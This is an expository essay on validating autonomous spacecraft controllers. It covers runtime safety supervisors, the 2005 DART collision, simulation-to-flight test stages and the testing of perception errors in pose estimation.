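| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit, predicting in 10-second steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Implicit, predicting in 1-second steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete | 4 to 15 ms | 60,000 ms |

Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the inspection task needs at most ten updates a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. The explicit and implicit filters easily met this rate on the radiation-tolerant board. Some runs of the discrete filter reached the 60-second cut-off, which could not have been predicted from its typical times. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 30 m in 60 seconds.

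Measured computation times also depend on which states are tested. On one commercial board, the explicit filter never took more than 5 milliseconds in states known to be safe, but it once took 148 milliseconds in a set that included possibly unsafe states. Such a delay is rarely dangerous by itself, since the robot in the braking example would move only 7 cm. But a supervisor has to be fast when the robot is near a limit, so engineers can't rely on timings from safe states alone.

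These results don't settle the question for a vehicle like the Mission Robotic Vehicle. Dunlap and colleagues consider radiation-tolerant hardware suitable for short missions in geosynchronous orbit and radiation-hardened hardware for long ones. They did not test any radiation-hardened processors, which are often slower.

### A warning before the failure

A watchdog predicts when a controller will perform poorly, which could give a supervisor or an operator more time to react. Hobbs and colleagues tested one called BetterNet. It reads the values inside a neural network as the network calculates a command and uses a statistical model to predict whether the spacecraft will meet its requirements. They fitted the model to simulation data and ran it on flight data from their small satellite, whose network had behaved similarly in ground tests.

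Besides avoiding the Sun, the satellite had to point within 30 degrees of its target direction. BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so an operator could have had nearly six minutes' warning.

The satellite turned away to protect its sensor because the Sun had moved close to the target direction, not because the network had malfunctioned. Engineers could probably have calculated this conflict from the Sun's predictable path, without looking inside the network. BetterNet also rated the situation as similar to its simulation data, so this flight didn't test how well it recognizes unfamiliar situations. Hobbs and colleagues report only this case, which isn't enough to estimate how often the watchdog would miss a failure or give a false alarm.

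The flight also shows why a supervisor needs priorities. When the Sun was too close to the target direction, no command could have met both requirements, so a filter that treated both as strict limits would have had no solution. The STARS interface lets operators rank the limits, but they have to decide before a conflict which one the spacecraft may break.

### The same wrong measurements

The strongest evidence against relying on a supervisor is a collision in orbit in April 2005. NASA's DART spacecraft (unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name) hit a satellite called MUBLCOM while trying to approach it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART's collision-avoidance software used the same navigation data as its guidance system.

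DART's main GPS receiver measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 m/s. About once every three minutes, the navigation software rejected its own position estimate and restarted from this faulty measurement. DART should have switched to accurate range measurements from another sensor at a waypoint 200 m behind the MUBLCOM satellite, but it missed the edge of the waypoint by less than 2 m and did not switch. It could still steer towards the satellite without an accurate measurement of the distance between them.

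DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but its data were wrong, so it couldn't take effective action. When the two spacecraft collided at 1.5 m/s, DART's navigation system estimated that it was 130 m from the other spacecraft and backing away at 0.3 m/s.

The probability argument for a supervisor is weaker if bad navigation data cause the plan's dangerous command, because the supervisor may then miss nearly all of the resulting failures instead of 1 in 100. The tests before launch couldn't reliably reveal the problem because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. Engineers had also changed how strongly the software relied on its own estimates late in development, without properly testing the effect.

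A separate range sensor for the supervisor would reduce the risk, as long as the same fault can't affect both sensors. Wider margins also help, but they can make the supervisor too cautious. In the braking example, a reading of 10 m could mean a true distance of 8 m, where the robot must already be braking, or 10 m, where it can still coast. A supervisor that always assumes 8 m will interrupt many harmless approaches, which is one way a supervisor can suppress a capable controller. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that when two states produce the same sensor readings but need different safe decisions, no supervisor can be both highly reliable and highly useful.

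### When there is no safe fallback

During an approach, the safest fallback may be to switch the thrusters off. Engineers call a path passively safe if the spacecraft would then drift without hitting the target. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) checks this for a range of possible positions, because the spacecraft's exact position is uncertain. For CAPSTONE 02, a rendezvous near the Moon, that range covers the true position with 99 percent confidence, and all of it must stay outside a sphere around the target for 48 hours.

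A robot can't grip a satellite while obeying a rule to stay outside a sphere around it. Stopping the robot may also be dangerous. Suppose a satellite turns at 0.08 rad/s and a gripper has half closed around a part 1 m from the axis. The part moves at 8 cm/s, and the robot has to move with it. If a supervisor stops the robot, the part can hit the gripper within a second. Opening the gripper first may be safer, but only if there is time and the part isn't already caught.

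Supervisors for this stage are still in early development. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) presents filters for a robot that approaches a tumbling satellite, turns with it and reaches for it with a seven-joint arm. One filter corrects the robot's thrust, another its turning and a third its arm, and each passes its result to the next. The filters' limits follow guidelines for spacecraft working close together, which ESA updated in 2024. Meinert and colleagues leave to future work both contact forces and guarantees for stopping the satellite's tumble after capture.

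### Testing the supervisor

A supervisor also needs testing, and much of that happens in simulation. Meinert and colleagues ran 100 random trials in Basilisk with different starting distances and tumbling rates, and the robot stayed within its approach corridor and pointing limits every time. By the formula for campaigns with no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The filters include no extra margin for unknown disturbances and don't correct for the way the moving arm pushes the robot's base. The evidence that these omissions are harmless comes from the same simulations.

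Ordinary runs of a good plan hardly test the supervisor. If the plan gives a dangerous command in 1 of 1,000 approaches, 2,995 runs will trigger the supervisor only about three times. Engineers therefore feed it bad commands on purpose. Meinert and colleagues removed the safety limits from their main controllers, Dunlap and colleagues used random commands, and Abate and colleagues had a person give commands with a joystick. Engineers can also use adaptive stress testing to search for combinations of bad commands and sensor errors that get past the supervisor.

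Engineers also have to count how often the supervisor intervenes. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) considers this number relevant when comparing complete systems, because a safe result may be due to either the controller or its supervisor. The STARS team found that networks trained with a supervisor can learn to depend on it in risky states unless the training penalizes each intervention. Such a network may pass every supervised test and then fail as soon as the supervisor receives a wrong measurement.

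## Does simulated motion predict real motion?

Random runs, bounds and worst-case searches all rely on a model of how the robot moves, and so do the braking distances that a supervisor enforces. If the real robot moves differently, neither 2,995 runs without a failure nor a valid proof shows that it is safe. Engineers check the model by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages and comparing the results.

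### From a simple simulation to flight

Hobbs and colleagues arrange these stages as a ladder:

1. A simple simulation uses textbook equations. It is fast enough for thousands of runs, so engineers use it for training, Monte Carlo campaigns and stress tests.
2. A detailed simulation represents more of the spacecraft, including effects such as actuators reaching their limits. Engineers check it against data from real spacecraft.
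3. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the plan runs on the flight processor while another computer simulates the spacecraft. This can reveal errors in timing and in the messages between programs.
4. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components, such as a control board, sensors or reaction wheels.
5. In physical emulation, a robot or mock-up moves through a laboratory or a water tank.
6. The last stage is a test in orbit.

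Later stages use more real equipment, but they don't always reproduce the motion better. In processor and hardware tests, a computer still calculates how the spacecraft moves. Hobbs and colleagues sent commands through a real control board, for example, but didn't measure the force that the actuators produced. In physical emulation, the laboratory adds forces of its own. Wang and colleagues compare most of the common set-ups:

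| Set-up | Reproduces | Distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat air-bearing table | Drifting and turning in one plane | No vertical motion or tumbling; extra mass, drag and tilt |
| Spherical air bearing | Rotation | Limited angles; imbalance |
| Arm hanging from cables | Arm motion and contact in three dimensions | Cable forces and lag |
| Industrial robots carrying mock-ups | Relative motion, as real sensors measure it | Calculated motion; delays during contact |
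| Water tank | Motion and rotation in all directions | Drag, buoyancy and the inertia of the water |

These distortions can be larger than the effects engineers want to study. If an air-bearing table tilts by a thousandth of a degree, gravity moves a floating robot 31 cm in one minute. In the first example of drift near the space station, leaving the orbit out of the simulation caused an error of only 7 cm over the same time.

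Supports also add mass. A 100 kg robot that extends a 10 kg load by 1 m moves back 9 cm in orbit, but only 6 cm on a 50 kg air-bearing carriage. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned controller may compensate for the apparatus as well as the robot's own dynamics.

Industrial robots have a different problem when the mock-ups touch. A sensor measures the contact force, a computer calculates how the spacecraft would respond, and the robots carry out that motion slightly late, which adds energy. In a perfectly springy contact lasting 0.1 seconds, a delay of 4 milliseconds makes two spacecraft separate about 20 percent faster than they met, which is impossible in a real collision between passive bodies.

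### A satellite that moved as simulated

Hobbs and colleagues used most of the test stages for the small satellite whose neural network kept a sensor from pointing at the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. They skipped physical emulation, mainly because the network didn't have to interpret sensor data such as camera images.

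The processor tests exposed the two attitude-command problems described earlier. Thousands of runs of the simple simulation had not prevented these problems, so another thousand might not have revealed either one.

In flight, the satellite behaved much as it had in all the ground tests. The simulated and real attitudes usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. The turning rates differed slightly in their noise and in how they settled. Even the simple simulation matched the flight closely, so for this satellite the later tests did more to correct the software than to improve the prediction of its motion.

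However, Hobbs and colleagues made the comparison after the flight and started every ground run from the satellite's true initial conditions. This was a fair test of the equations of motion, but it wasn't a forecast. Before a flight, nobody knows the starting state exactly. An unnoticed speed error of 1 cm/s would put a robot drifting towards a satellite 6 m from its predicted position after ten minutes, even if every equation were correct.

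Hobbs and colleagues accept this and consider ground tests useful mainly for showing trends and the expected range of performance. Engineers could test such a range by simulating many plausible starting states before launch, recording the spread of results, and then checking whether the flight falls inside it. The published comparison doesn't include this check.

Whether a 5-degree error matters depends on the margin. The sensor had to stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. If a simulation predicts a closest angle of 55 degrees, that error doesn't change the result, but if it predicts 47 degrees, the real satellite may break the limit. A requirement score near zero is therefore weak evidence about the real satellite, even when the simulator is good.

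### A real camera in place of a simulated one

Golan, Zin and colleagues at Stanford (2025) ran the same navigation and control software with a simulated camera and then with a real one to measure how much the simulated camera could mislead engineers (*Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*).

For the approach from 75 km, the real camera looked through lenses at a small screen showing the simulated scene. Below 10 m, one industrial robot carried the camera and another carried a model satellite. A lamp imitated the Sun, and light boxes imitated sunlight reflected from the Earth.

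| Result | Simulated camera | Real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Position error at the last far-range waypoint | 3.4 km | 7.8 km |
| Average position error at close range | 9.1 cm | 18.1 cm |
| Total speed change at far range | 7.15 m/s | 6.28 m/s |
| Total speed change at close range | 3.3 cm/s | 4.4 cm/s |

The position errors were about twice as large with the real camera as with the simulated one. At far range, this hardly affects the decision, because the simulation alone already showed that the spacecraft needed another navigation method by the last waypoint, only 50 m from the target, since a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. At close range, the difference could matter more. If the spacecraft had to know its position to within 15 cm on average, it would meet that requirement with the simulated camera but not with the real one.

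Propellant use alone can be a misleading measure of how well an approach went. At close range, the real camera led to a third more manoeuvring, partly because the target was in harsh shadow and not fully in view. At far range it led to less, which could look like an improvement, but the controller made fewer corrections because its position estimates were poor.

Golan and colleagues ran each comparison once, so it is uncertain how much the errors would vary between runs. Both versions also used ideal thrusters, which changed the spacecraft's speed instantly by exactly the commanded amount. The tests therefore provide little evidence about thruster errors. They did reveal failures that the software-only campaigns had missed, but neither version has yet been compared with data from space.

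### A free-flying robot on the space station

In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in orbit on NASA's Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that flies with electric fans. They replaced its standard controller with a small neural network. The network used the robot's speed, its spin, and its distance and angle from the goal to compute the force and torque.

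Researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning on 10,000 simulated robots at once. The first task was to move half a metre without turning. Over 22 levels, the simulator introduced more varied goals, larger turns and changes in mass. Training included different masses because nobody knew whether Astrobee would carry a payload during the flight test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Training simulator | 92.0 percent of trials ended within 10 cm and 20 degrees of the goal |
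| NASA's Astrobee simulator | The robot completed a half-metre undocking, less smoothly than with the standard controller |
| Granite table | The robot undocked in one plane, with and without its arm |
| Space station | The robot undocked, turned, moved and docked again |

When the robot undocked in orbit, it stopped short of the half-metre goal but within the allowed error. The network had never trained in orbit, so the test shows that a controller can learn to fly in a simulator and then work in weightlessness.

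The flight doesn't confirm the 92 percent success rate from simulation. In the simulator, Stewart and colleagues repeated 10,000 trials with ten random seeds, and the success rate varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between seeds. They report no success rate for the flight. If the robot tried each of the four manoeuvres once and succeeded every time, its failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent at 95 percent confidence, even assuming the trials were independent. The small variation between seeds shows only that the simulated rate is precise, and the few flights can't show how closely that rate applies to the real robot.

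Stewart and colleagues trained two other networks. One trained without a gradual increase in difficulty and reached its goal in only about 10 percent of simulated trials. The other trained with larger changes in mass and succeeded in 95 percent, slightly more than the network that flew. They had no time to fly this second network but believe that their other simulation results would also have held up on the station. Flying one network can't test that belief, because engineers would need to fly at least two with different simulated results to see whether the better one in simulation also does better in reality.

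The station also differs from the places where servicing robots work. Astrobee uses fans to propel itself through the cabin air. Wang and colleagues point out that these flights don't reproduce the vacuum outside or contact with an uncontrolled satellite.

### A water tank with the same tolerance

A robot on a granite table can move in only one plane. In a water tank, it can move and turn in every direction, but it has to push water aside. A 100 kg sphere that neither sinks nor floats accelerates as if it had a mass of 150 kg, and drag slows it whenever its thrusters are off. A plan that works in the tank may therefore be easier or harder to carry out in space.

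Verhagen, Krantz and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Space Robotics in Underwater Environments via Disturbance Robustness Equivalency*, deal with this by giving the two plans the same tolerance to disturbance. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers write the mission in signal temporal logic. In one test, the robot had to visit one area between 20 and 25 seconds, another within 37 seconds, and one of two further areas from 50 to 55 seconds.
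2. A planner finds a path for the space robot that meets these requirements while leaving thrust in reserve. It calculates the largest factor α by which the assumed disturbances could grow before the robot no longer had enough thrust to complete the mission.
3. The underwater robot follows the same path, but the planner changes the duration until α is the same.
4. During the test, a program estimates the disturbances from the robot's motion. If they stay within α times the assumed limits and the robot completes the mission, the test counts as evidence for the space plan.

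The planner maximizes α while keeping the commands u within U ⊖ αD. U is the set of available forces and torques, D is the set of assumed disturbances, and ⊖ removes the part of U needed to cancel the disturbances. This expression omits a matrix that converts disturbances into the thrust needed to cancel them.

For a robot moving along a line, the thrust left for planned motion is its maximum thrust minus α times the assumed disturbance. The space robot in these tests could push with 1.42 N, and the assumed disturbance was 0.64 N. With α = 1.31, it reserved 0.84 N for disturbances and had 0.58 N left. The underwater robot could push with 21 N against an assumed disturbance of 10 N, so it reserved 13.1 N and had 7.9 N left. Following a path in half the time takes four times the acceleration, so shortening the mission can use up the spare thrust.

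The controller for both robots uses the equations of the space robot. Underwater, an extra calculation adds the thrust needed to cancel drag and the other effects of the water.

| | Mission in one plane | Mission in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance α | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Planned duration in space | 75 s | 90 s |
| Duration underwater | 65.5 s | 80.4 s |
| Largest deviation underwater | 11 cm | 13 cm |
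| Largest deviation of the space robot | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Allowed deviation | 25 cm | 19 cm |

Both underwater tests met their requirements, and the estimated disturbances stayed within the limits. The "space robot" was a platform on air bearings in the first mission and a CubeSat simulated in Basilisk in the second. The experiments show that the method gives consistent results across three substitutes for orbit, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a real flight.

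Verhagen and colleagues also assume that the controller detects and cancels every disturbance immediately. If it doesn't, two robots with the same α can respond very differently. α measures only strength, so it wouldn't reveal a weakness to well-timed pushes like those in the earlier spring-and-damper example.

The tests used motion-capture cameras to measure the robots' positions, so they didn't cover navigation errors. Engineers also adjusted the controller's settings separately for the underwater robot to make it more stable, so the plan tested in the tank was slightly different, although most of the software stayed the same.

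### High fidelity or wide variation

Some engineers make an imperfect simulator more detailed, while others vary its conditions so widely that reality should fall within the range. In *Robot Learning Beyond Earth*, Orsula (2025) argues for variation. The thesis introduces Space Robotics Bench, which can generate different terrains, objects and physical properties for each simulated robot.

Orsula tested the idea with a four-wheeled rover on 20 tons of basalt gravel in a laboratory in Luxembourg. Neural networks learned in simulation to follow a moving target and then drove the real rover without further training. The table shows their average distance from the target at three speeds:

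| Training | 5 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 25 cm/s | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One terrain, fixed physics | 3.4 cm | 4.2 cm | 4.4 cm | 17 h |
| One terrain, random physics and noise | 2.5 cm | 3.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 17 h |
| Many terrains, random physics and noise | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 17.5 h |
| The same, then detailed gravel physics | 2.2 cm | 3.3 cm | 4.3 cm | 99.5 h |

Randomizing the physics and adding noise produced most of the improvement at the two lower speeds, and varying the terrain helped mainly at the highest. The detailed simulation, which modelled the ground as millions of particles, took another 82 hours, made little difference at low speed and gave a worse result at 25 cm/s.

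This supports variation as the option that needs less computation for this task. It is weaker evidence against fidelity, because the network trained with detailed physics only for the last one million steps, after 20 million steps with simpler physics. A network that trained with detailed physics from the start might have done better.

The lunar grasping trials in the same thesis showed a larger difference. A robot arm had to pick up previously unseen rocks using a three-dimensional map of the scene. It succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts after training with full variation and in 2 of 25 after training with less. If the two networks were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. With camera images instead of a map, the difference was smaller, at 5 successes to 3.

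Wang and colleagues caution that each network was the best of three trained separately, so the trials don't show how much the results would vary if engineers repeated the training. They also note that the simulator used Earth's gravity, which matched the laboratory but not the Moon.

The networks trained with less variation succeeded much more often in their own simulator than on the real robot. Orsula concludes that they had adapted to a small, predictable set of scenes. Engineers can reduce the risk of overestimating a plan by testing it in versions of the simulator that were not used to train it, much as a Monte Carlo campaign should use new draws after every redesign.

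Variation helps only with effects that the simulator includes. When Orsula gave a rover network images from a depth camera, its average error at 15 cm/s rose from 3.3 to 9.2 cm. The real gravel produced noisy images with missing patches, while the simulated images were clean.

### What recorded flights can test

To test the simulator after a flight, engineers can feed it the recorded commands and compare the simulated motion with the recorded motion. But as Wang and colleagues point out, this can't validate a plan that has changed since the flight, because the recording only shows how the robot moved under the old commands.

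Suppose that under the old plan, a robot approached a satellite at 0.5 m/s and started braking 10 m away, slowing by 0.02 m/s every second. Under the new plan, it starts braking at 8 m. In the recording, the robot has already slowed to 0.41 m/s at that distance, but under the new plan it would still be moving at 0.5 m/s. A replay would therefore test the new plan in an easier situation than the robot would actually face.

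Recordings are still useful for explaining why the simulation and the flight differed. Wang and colleagues recommend aligning commands, measurements and actuator states by time, which can distinguish a late actuator from a false reading, as it did for the reaction wheels of the small satellite InnoCube. Engineers can then correct the simulator or the plan and run the new version in a closed loop. They should repeat both the conditions that caused the difference and the original range of tests, because correcting one problem can cause another.

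Wang and colleagues distinguish verification, calibration and validation, following NASA-STD-7009B, NASA's standard for models and simulations. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Calibration adjusts the model to fit measurements. Validation compares the model with measurements. It needs data that the engineers didn't use for calibration. If they adjust the simulated thruster's strength until the simulation matches one flight, the match is no evidence that the simulation will predict the next flight.

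They also ask engineers to report any use of a model outside the range of masses, contact conditions and delays in which they tested it. One of Orsula's rover experiments shows that performance can change suddenly outside such a range, with little warning from tests within it. With a filter smoothing the network's commands, the average error was 2.6 cm at 5 cm/s and 5.0 cm at 15 cm/s, but it jumped to 64.9 cm at 25 cm/s because the filter delayed the commands too much.

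### From free flight to contact

Contact is a more serious case of the same problem. During an approach, the robot's motion depends on mass, inertia, thrust and outside forces. The stiffness of the gripper and the friction of its fingers have no effect until the robot touches something, so even a perfect match between simulated and real approaches provides no information about them.

Suppose two simulators differ only in contact stiffness, and both simulate a 100 kg robot approaching a much heavier satellite at 5 cm/s. If the contact acts like a spring, the peak force is v√(km), where v is the speed, k the stiffness and m the robot's mass. The peak is about 16 N with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 158 N with 100,000 N/m, which might damage a part that survives 16 N. Because both simulators predict the same motion before contact, only a contact test can show which is right.

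A successful grip doesn't finish the task either. Wang and colleagues treat reaching the gripping position, making contact, holding on, and stabilizing the joined spacecraft as separate stages, since a robot can succeed at one and fail at the next. Contact forces between the two spacecraft can't remove their combined momentum. If a 100 kg robot at rest grips a 2,000 kg satellite drifting at 1 cm/s, the pair continues at about 0.95 cm/s until the robot's thrusters stop it.

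The capture experiment on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII provides some flight evidence on contact. The robot used camera images to approach its target and force measurements to control the contact. But the target carried visual markers and could move only within the play of a partly released docking mechanism. The operators had also switched off the main spacecraft's attitude control. Even if a simulator reproduced this capture correctly, engineers would need other evidence before they could trust it for a freely tumbling satellite without markers.

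## Can simulation test mistaken perception?

Even if a simulator predicts a robot's motion perfectly, the real robot can hit a satellite because it has misjudged the satellite's position. Perception is the step that turns sensor readings into estimates of position, attitude and speed. Engineers can add errors to this step in a simulator, but they have to decide which ones. Random noise is the easiest to simulate, but a robot can also average it out more easily than other errors.

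### Why noise is a weak test

Suppose a robot must place its gripper within 3 cm of the right spot on a satellite's ring, and each camera image gives the ring's position with a random error of typically 10 cm. If the errors are independent, averaging the position estimates from N images divides the typical error by √N, so 100 images reduce it to 1 cm. The robot then misses in about 3 of 1,000 attempts.

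If an engineer measured the camera's mounting angle incorrectly, the error might instead be 10 cm in the same direction in every image. The average of 100 images would still be wrong by 10 cm, and the robot would miss every time. If the images also contain random errors, averaging can hide the problem, because software that judges accuracy by how much the readings scatter would report an uncertainty of 1 cm when the real error is about 10 cm.

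| Error | Example | Effect of averaging 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter by 10 cm | Error falls to 1 cm |
| Constant bias | Every reading is 10 cm too far left | Error stays at 10 cm |
| Stale data | The newest image is half a second old | Error grows if the target moves, because the average includes even older images |
| Loss of the target | Glare hides the ring | No measurements to average |
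| Confident misidentification | The software confuses two similar sides of a satellite | Error stays if the software repeats the mistake |

A plan needs a different response to each error. It can predict the target's motion to make up for an old image, or back away when it loses the target. Handling a bias usually requires a second, independent sensor. After a confident misidentification, the plan continues because nothing in its data looks wrong. A test campaign that simulates only noise doesn't test any of these responses.

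Stale data is easy to overlook because the plan may still send commands on time. Wang and colleagues point out that sending commands more often doesn't necessarily provide fresher feedback. For example, a controller can send ten commands a second that all depend on the same one-second-old image.

### Three ways to add the errors

The method that takes the least computation is to change the state estimate directly. The simulator adds an error to the robot's true position and passes the result to the plan. Runs are fast, so engineers can try thousands of biases, delays and gaps, or let an optimizer look for the worst combination. But this method skips the vision software, so engineers have to know what errors that software makes.

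They also have to know when the errors occur. A simulator that removes 10 percent of the images at random will almost never produce a long gap between images, just as independent draws almost never keep a thruster stuck on. In orbit, the Sun may shine into the camera for 30 seconds, and only a gap that long tests whether the robot can wait safely.

Engineers can render images and pass them to the real vision software. This can reveal causes of failure that nobody listed in advance. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a camera-guided robot in a simulated office. A program sorted the robot's collisions into groups without being given a list of causes. The groups included collisions involving thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and gaps that the robot misjudged. Several groups matched causes that researchers had already identified by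 hand.

Rendered images contain only the effects that the renderer models. Golan and colleagues note that Basilisk, for example, doesn't model the physics of the camera when it renders images. A network may therefore work well on Basilisk's images but fail when a real lens scatters sunlight.

Testing a real camera in front of a moving mock-up avoids this problem. ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) describes tests in a long, dark room with two robotic arms on 33 m rails. One arm held a spacecraft's navigation unit, and the other held a scale model of a satellite. A single lamp imitated the Sun. The developers want the system to work in complete darkness and when reflected sunlight blinds the camera.

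These tests include real glare, but they run in real time and only at distances that fit in the room. The camera also relied on black-and-white markers resembling QR codes to locate the model. The older communications satellites that the Mission Robotic Vehicle will service were not designed to carry such markers, so success with them is weak evidence that the camera would locate a satellite on such a mission.

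The three methods work best together. Golan and colleagues switch from rendered images to a real camera facing a screen, and then to one facing a lit mock-up, so they can separate camera errors from lighting errors. Engineers can measure how large the errors are and how long they last, then add errors of the same kind directly to the state estimate in thousands of fast runs.

### Searching for damaging images

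In 2020, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the search for likely failures to camera images. A simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s while a camera on its wing took one picture per second. The software reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a neural network converted them into a rudder command. In all 400 random runs, the aircraft was within about 1 m of the taxiway's centre line after 20 seconds.

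The search then looked for pixel changes that would steer the aircraft more than 10 m from the centre line. Choosing a change for each of 128 pixels at every step would have taken too long, so the search selected only a direction and the largest change allowed in any pixel. A program for analysing neural networks then calculated which pattern of changes within that limit would turn the rudder most.

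The search found no failure when brightness could change by at most 0.027, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With a limit of 0.028, it found changes that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and with a limit of 0.040, in 11. The method treats small changes as more likely than large ones, but the sequence of 11 larger changes was still more likely than the sequence of 26 smaller ones because it required fewer unlikely changes.

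This test needed a closed loop. Checking the pictures one by one couldn't have shown the failure, because a single wrong rudder command may do no harm if the network corrects it over the next few pictures. But a skid mark or puddle is unlikely to produce the calculated pattern in 26 consecutive pictures, and the result doesn't show how often the network's weakness would matter. The search may also have missed a failure at 0.027.

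*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) tries to replace the search with a bound. Proofs are difficult for camera-guided robots because no simple equation links the robot's position to the pixels, so the paper trains a second network to generate the image from the robot's state. A verification program can then follow a whole set of starting states through repeated cycles of image, command and motion.

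In four benchmarks, paths calculated with this network were 1.2 to 50 times closer to those of the original closed loop than paths calculated with an earlier type of image generator. The guarantees still apply only to the loop with generated images. The paper says the method may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, and a satellite tumbling in direct sunlight would undergo such lighting changes.

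*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) compares six robot-control models under eleven kinds of visual difficulty. Stale images and missing camera views were among the most disruptive. But hiding the target object often made little difference, probably because the models had learned where objects usually are. A robot may therefore pass a perception test by reaching to the target's usual position. Engineers can prevent this by moving the target between runs, including to positions that never occurred in training.

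### Average errors and rare large ones

For spacecraft, the main perception task is pose estimation, finding a target's position and orientation from an image. The standard test is SPEED+, a set of images from Stanford and ESA. It contains about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real photographs of a mock-up. The photographs use either soft light like that reflected from the Earth ("lightbox") or harsh light like direct sunlight ("sunlamp").

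*Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) reports average attitude errors of 1.17 degrees in soft light and 1.56 degrees in harsh light, compared with previous best results of 1.75 and 2.66 degrees. In an image cropped to the satellite, a neural network locates eleven known points on the satellite. A solver then finds the pose that would make those points appear where the network located them.

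The network trained only on rendered images, so these results are good evidence that rendering can prepare vision software for real photographs. Accuracy still depends on the method. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) lists three recent systems that calculate the pose directly, without locating points first, and their average attitude errors range from about 12 to 29 degrees.

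Church and Nikolian used the real photographs to choose some of their settings, which could make the results look too good. To check this, they chose one network's settings on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, so the effect was probably small. More importantly, they cropped each photograph using the satellite's true position, so the test doesn't show whether a robot could find the satellite in the first place.

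An error of 1.5 degrees shifts the estimated position of a part 1 m from the satellite's centre by 2.6 cm, which a robot may be able to correct as it gets closer. The rare large errors are more dangerous. The best version failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because the image was nearly black or full of glare. In many of these failures, the network reversed the two sides of the nearly symmetric satellite. A check on the calculated distance would have caught only one such reversal under each kind of light, because the distance was plausible in the others.

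The network's confidence was a better warning. In a simpler version with one network, the typical confidence in soft light was 0.92 for correct attitudes and 0.31 for reversed ones. Discarding the 2 percent of photographs with the lowest confidence removed every reversal. A plan can handle a missing measurement more easily than a wrong one. But Church and Nikolian chose the 2 percent cutoff after they knew which photographs had failed, so the network could still make a mistake with high confidence on new images.

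The timing of the lost measurements matters too. At one image per second, losing 2 percent of the measurements in an hour means losing 72. A robot can easily ignore 72 separate one-second gaps, but if the losses are consecutive, a robot approaching at 5 cm/s travels 3.6 m without a measurement. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) explains that the poses in SPEED+ are random and don't follow an approach, so the dataset can't show whether scattered or consecutive losses are more likely.

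Accurate estimates can also arrive late. Church and Nikolian ran one of their networks on a small computer from a family that has flown in orbit. Analysing four rotated copies of an image took 0.5 seconds at full power and 1.6 seconds in the lowest power mode. At 0.08 rad/s, the rate in the earlier gripping example, a satellite turns 2.3 degrees in the shorter time and 7.5 degrees in the longer. Unless the software predicts this motion, the delay causes a larger error than the network does.

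SHIRT, a related dataset, contains image sequences, including one of a slow approach to a tumbling spacecraft. *HAT* (Lopo, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) used it to test seven methods that need a shape model of the target but no training on it. Their average attitude errors ranged from 80 to 113 degrees. Random guessing would give about 127 degrees, so these methods were only moderately better than chance.

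Following the satellite from image to image doesn't always make attitude estimates more accurate. HAT keeps several possible attitudes and uses the motion between images to choose among them. In one version, this made the errors more consistent but raised their average from 93.5 to 103.8 degrees. The satellite turned by a median of 4.1 degrees between images, and fast rotation can make the tracking software underestimate the motion. On a different set of rendered images, with a median turn of 0.41 degrees, the same version had an average error of 4.2 degrees.

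Lopo and colleagues also tried a rule that favours smooth motion, but it didn't improve the result. Software that has a satellite's front and back reversed can still show it turning smoothly, so engineers who check only whether an estimate is steady would miss this error.

SHIRT also can't show what happens after a mistake. Its images were taken along a fixed path, so they don't change if a wrong estimate makes the robot turn away from the satellite. Engineers need a closed-loop test to find out whether the next image would lead the robot to correct the error or make it worse.

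### Three accidents and what their simulations left out

Official accounts of three failed missions show how such omissions can matter. In each case, the software detected that its estimate disagreed with a measurement, then resolved the disagreement incorrectly.

In the tests before DART's collision in 2005, the simulated GPS receiver lacked the real one's velocity error. According to NASA, nobody corrected the simulation because most of the team didn't know that the navigation software used the measured velocity after every reset. The requirements allowed a velocity error of up to 2 m/s, so even a simple test at that limit could have exposed the problem.

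Engineers had also left a unit conversion out of the simulation, and they discovered this only after most of the hardware-in-the-loop tests. Correcting the mistake led to the late change in how strongly the software relied on its own estimates, and they had no time to test that change properly. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle of resets.

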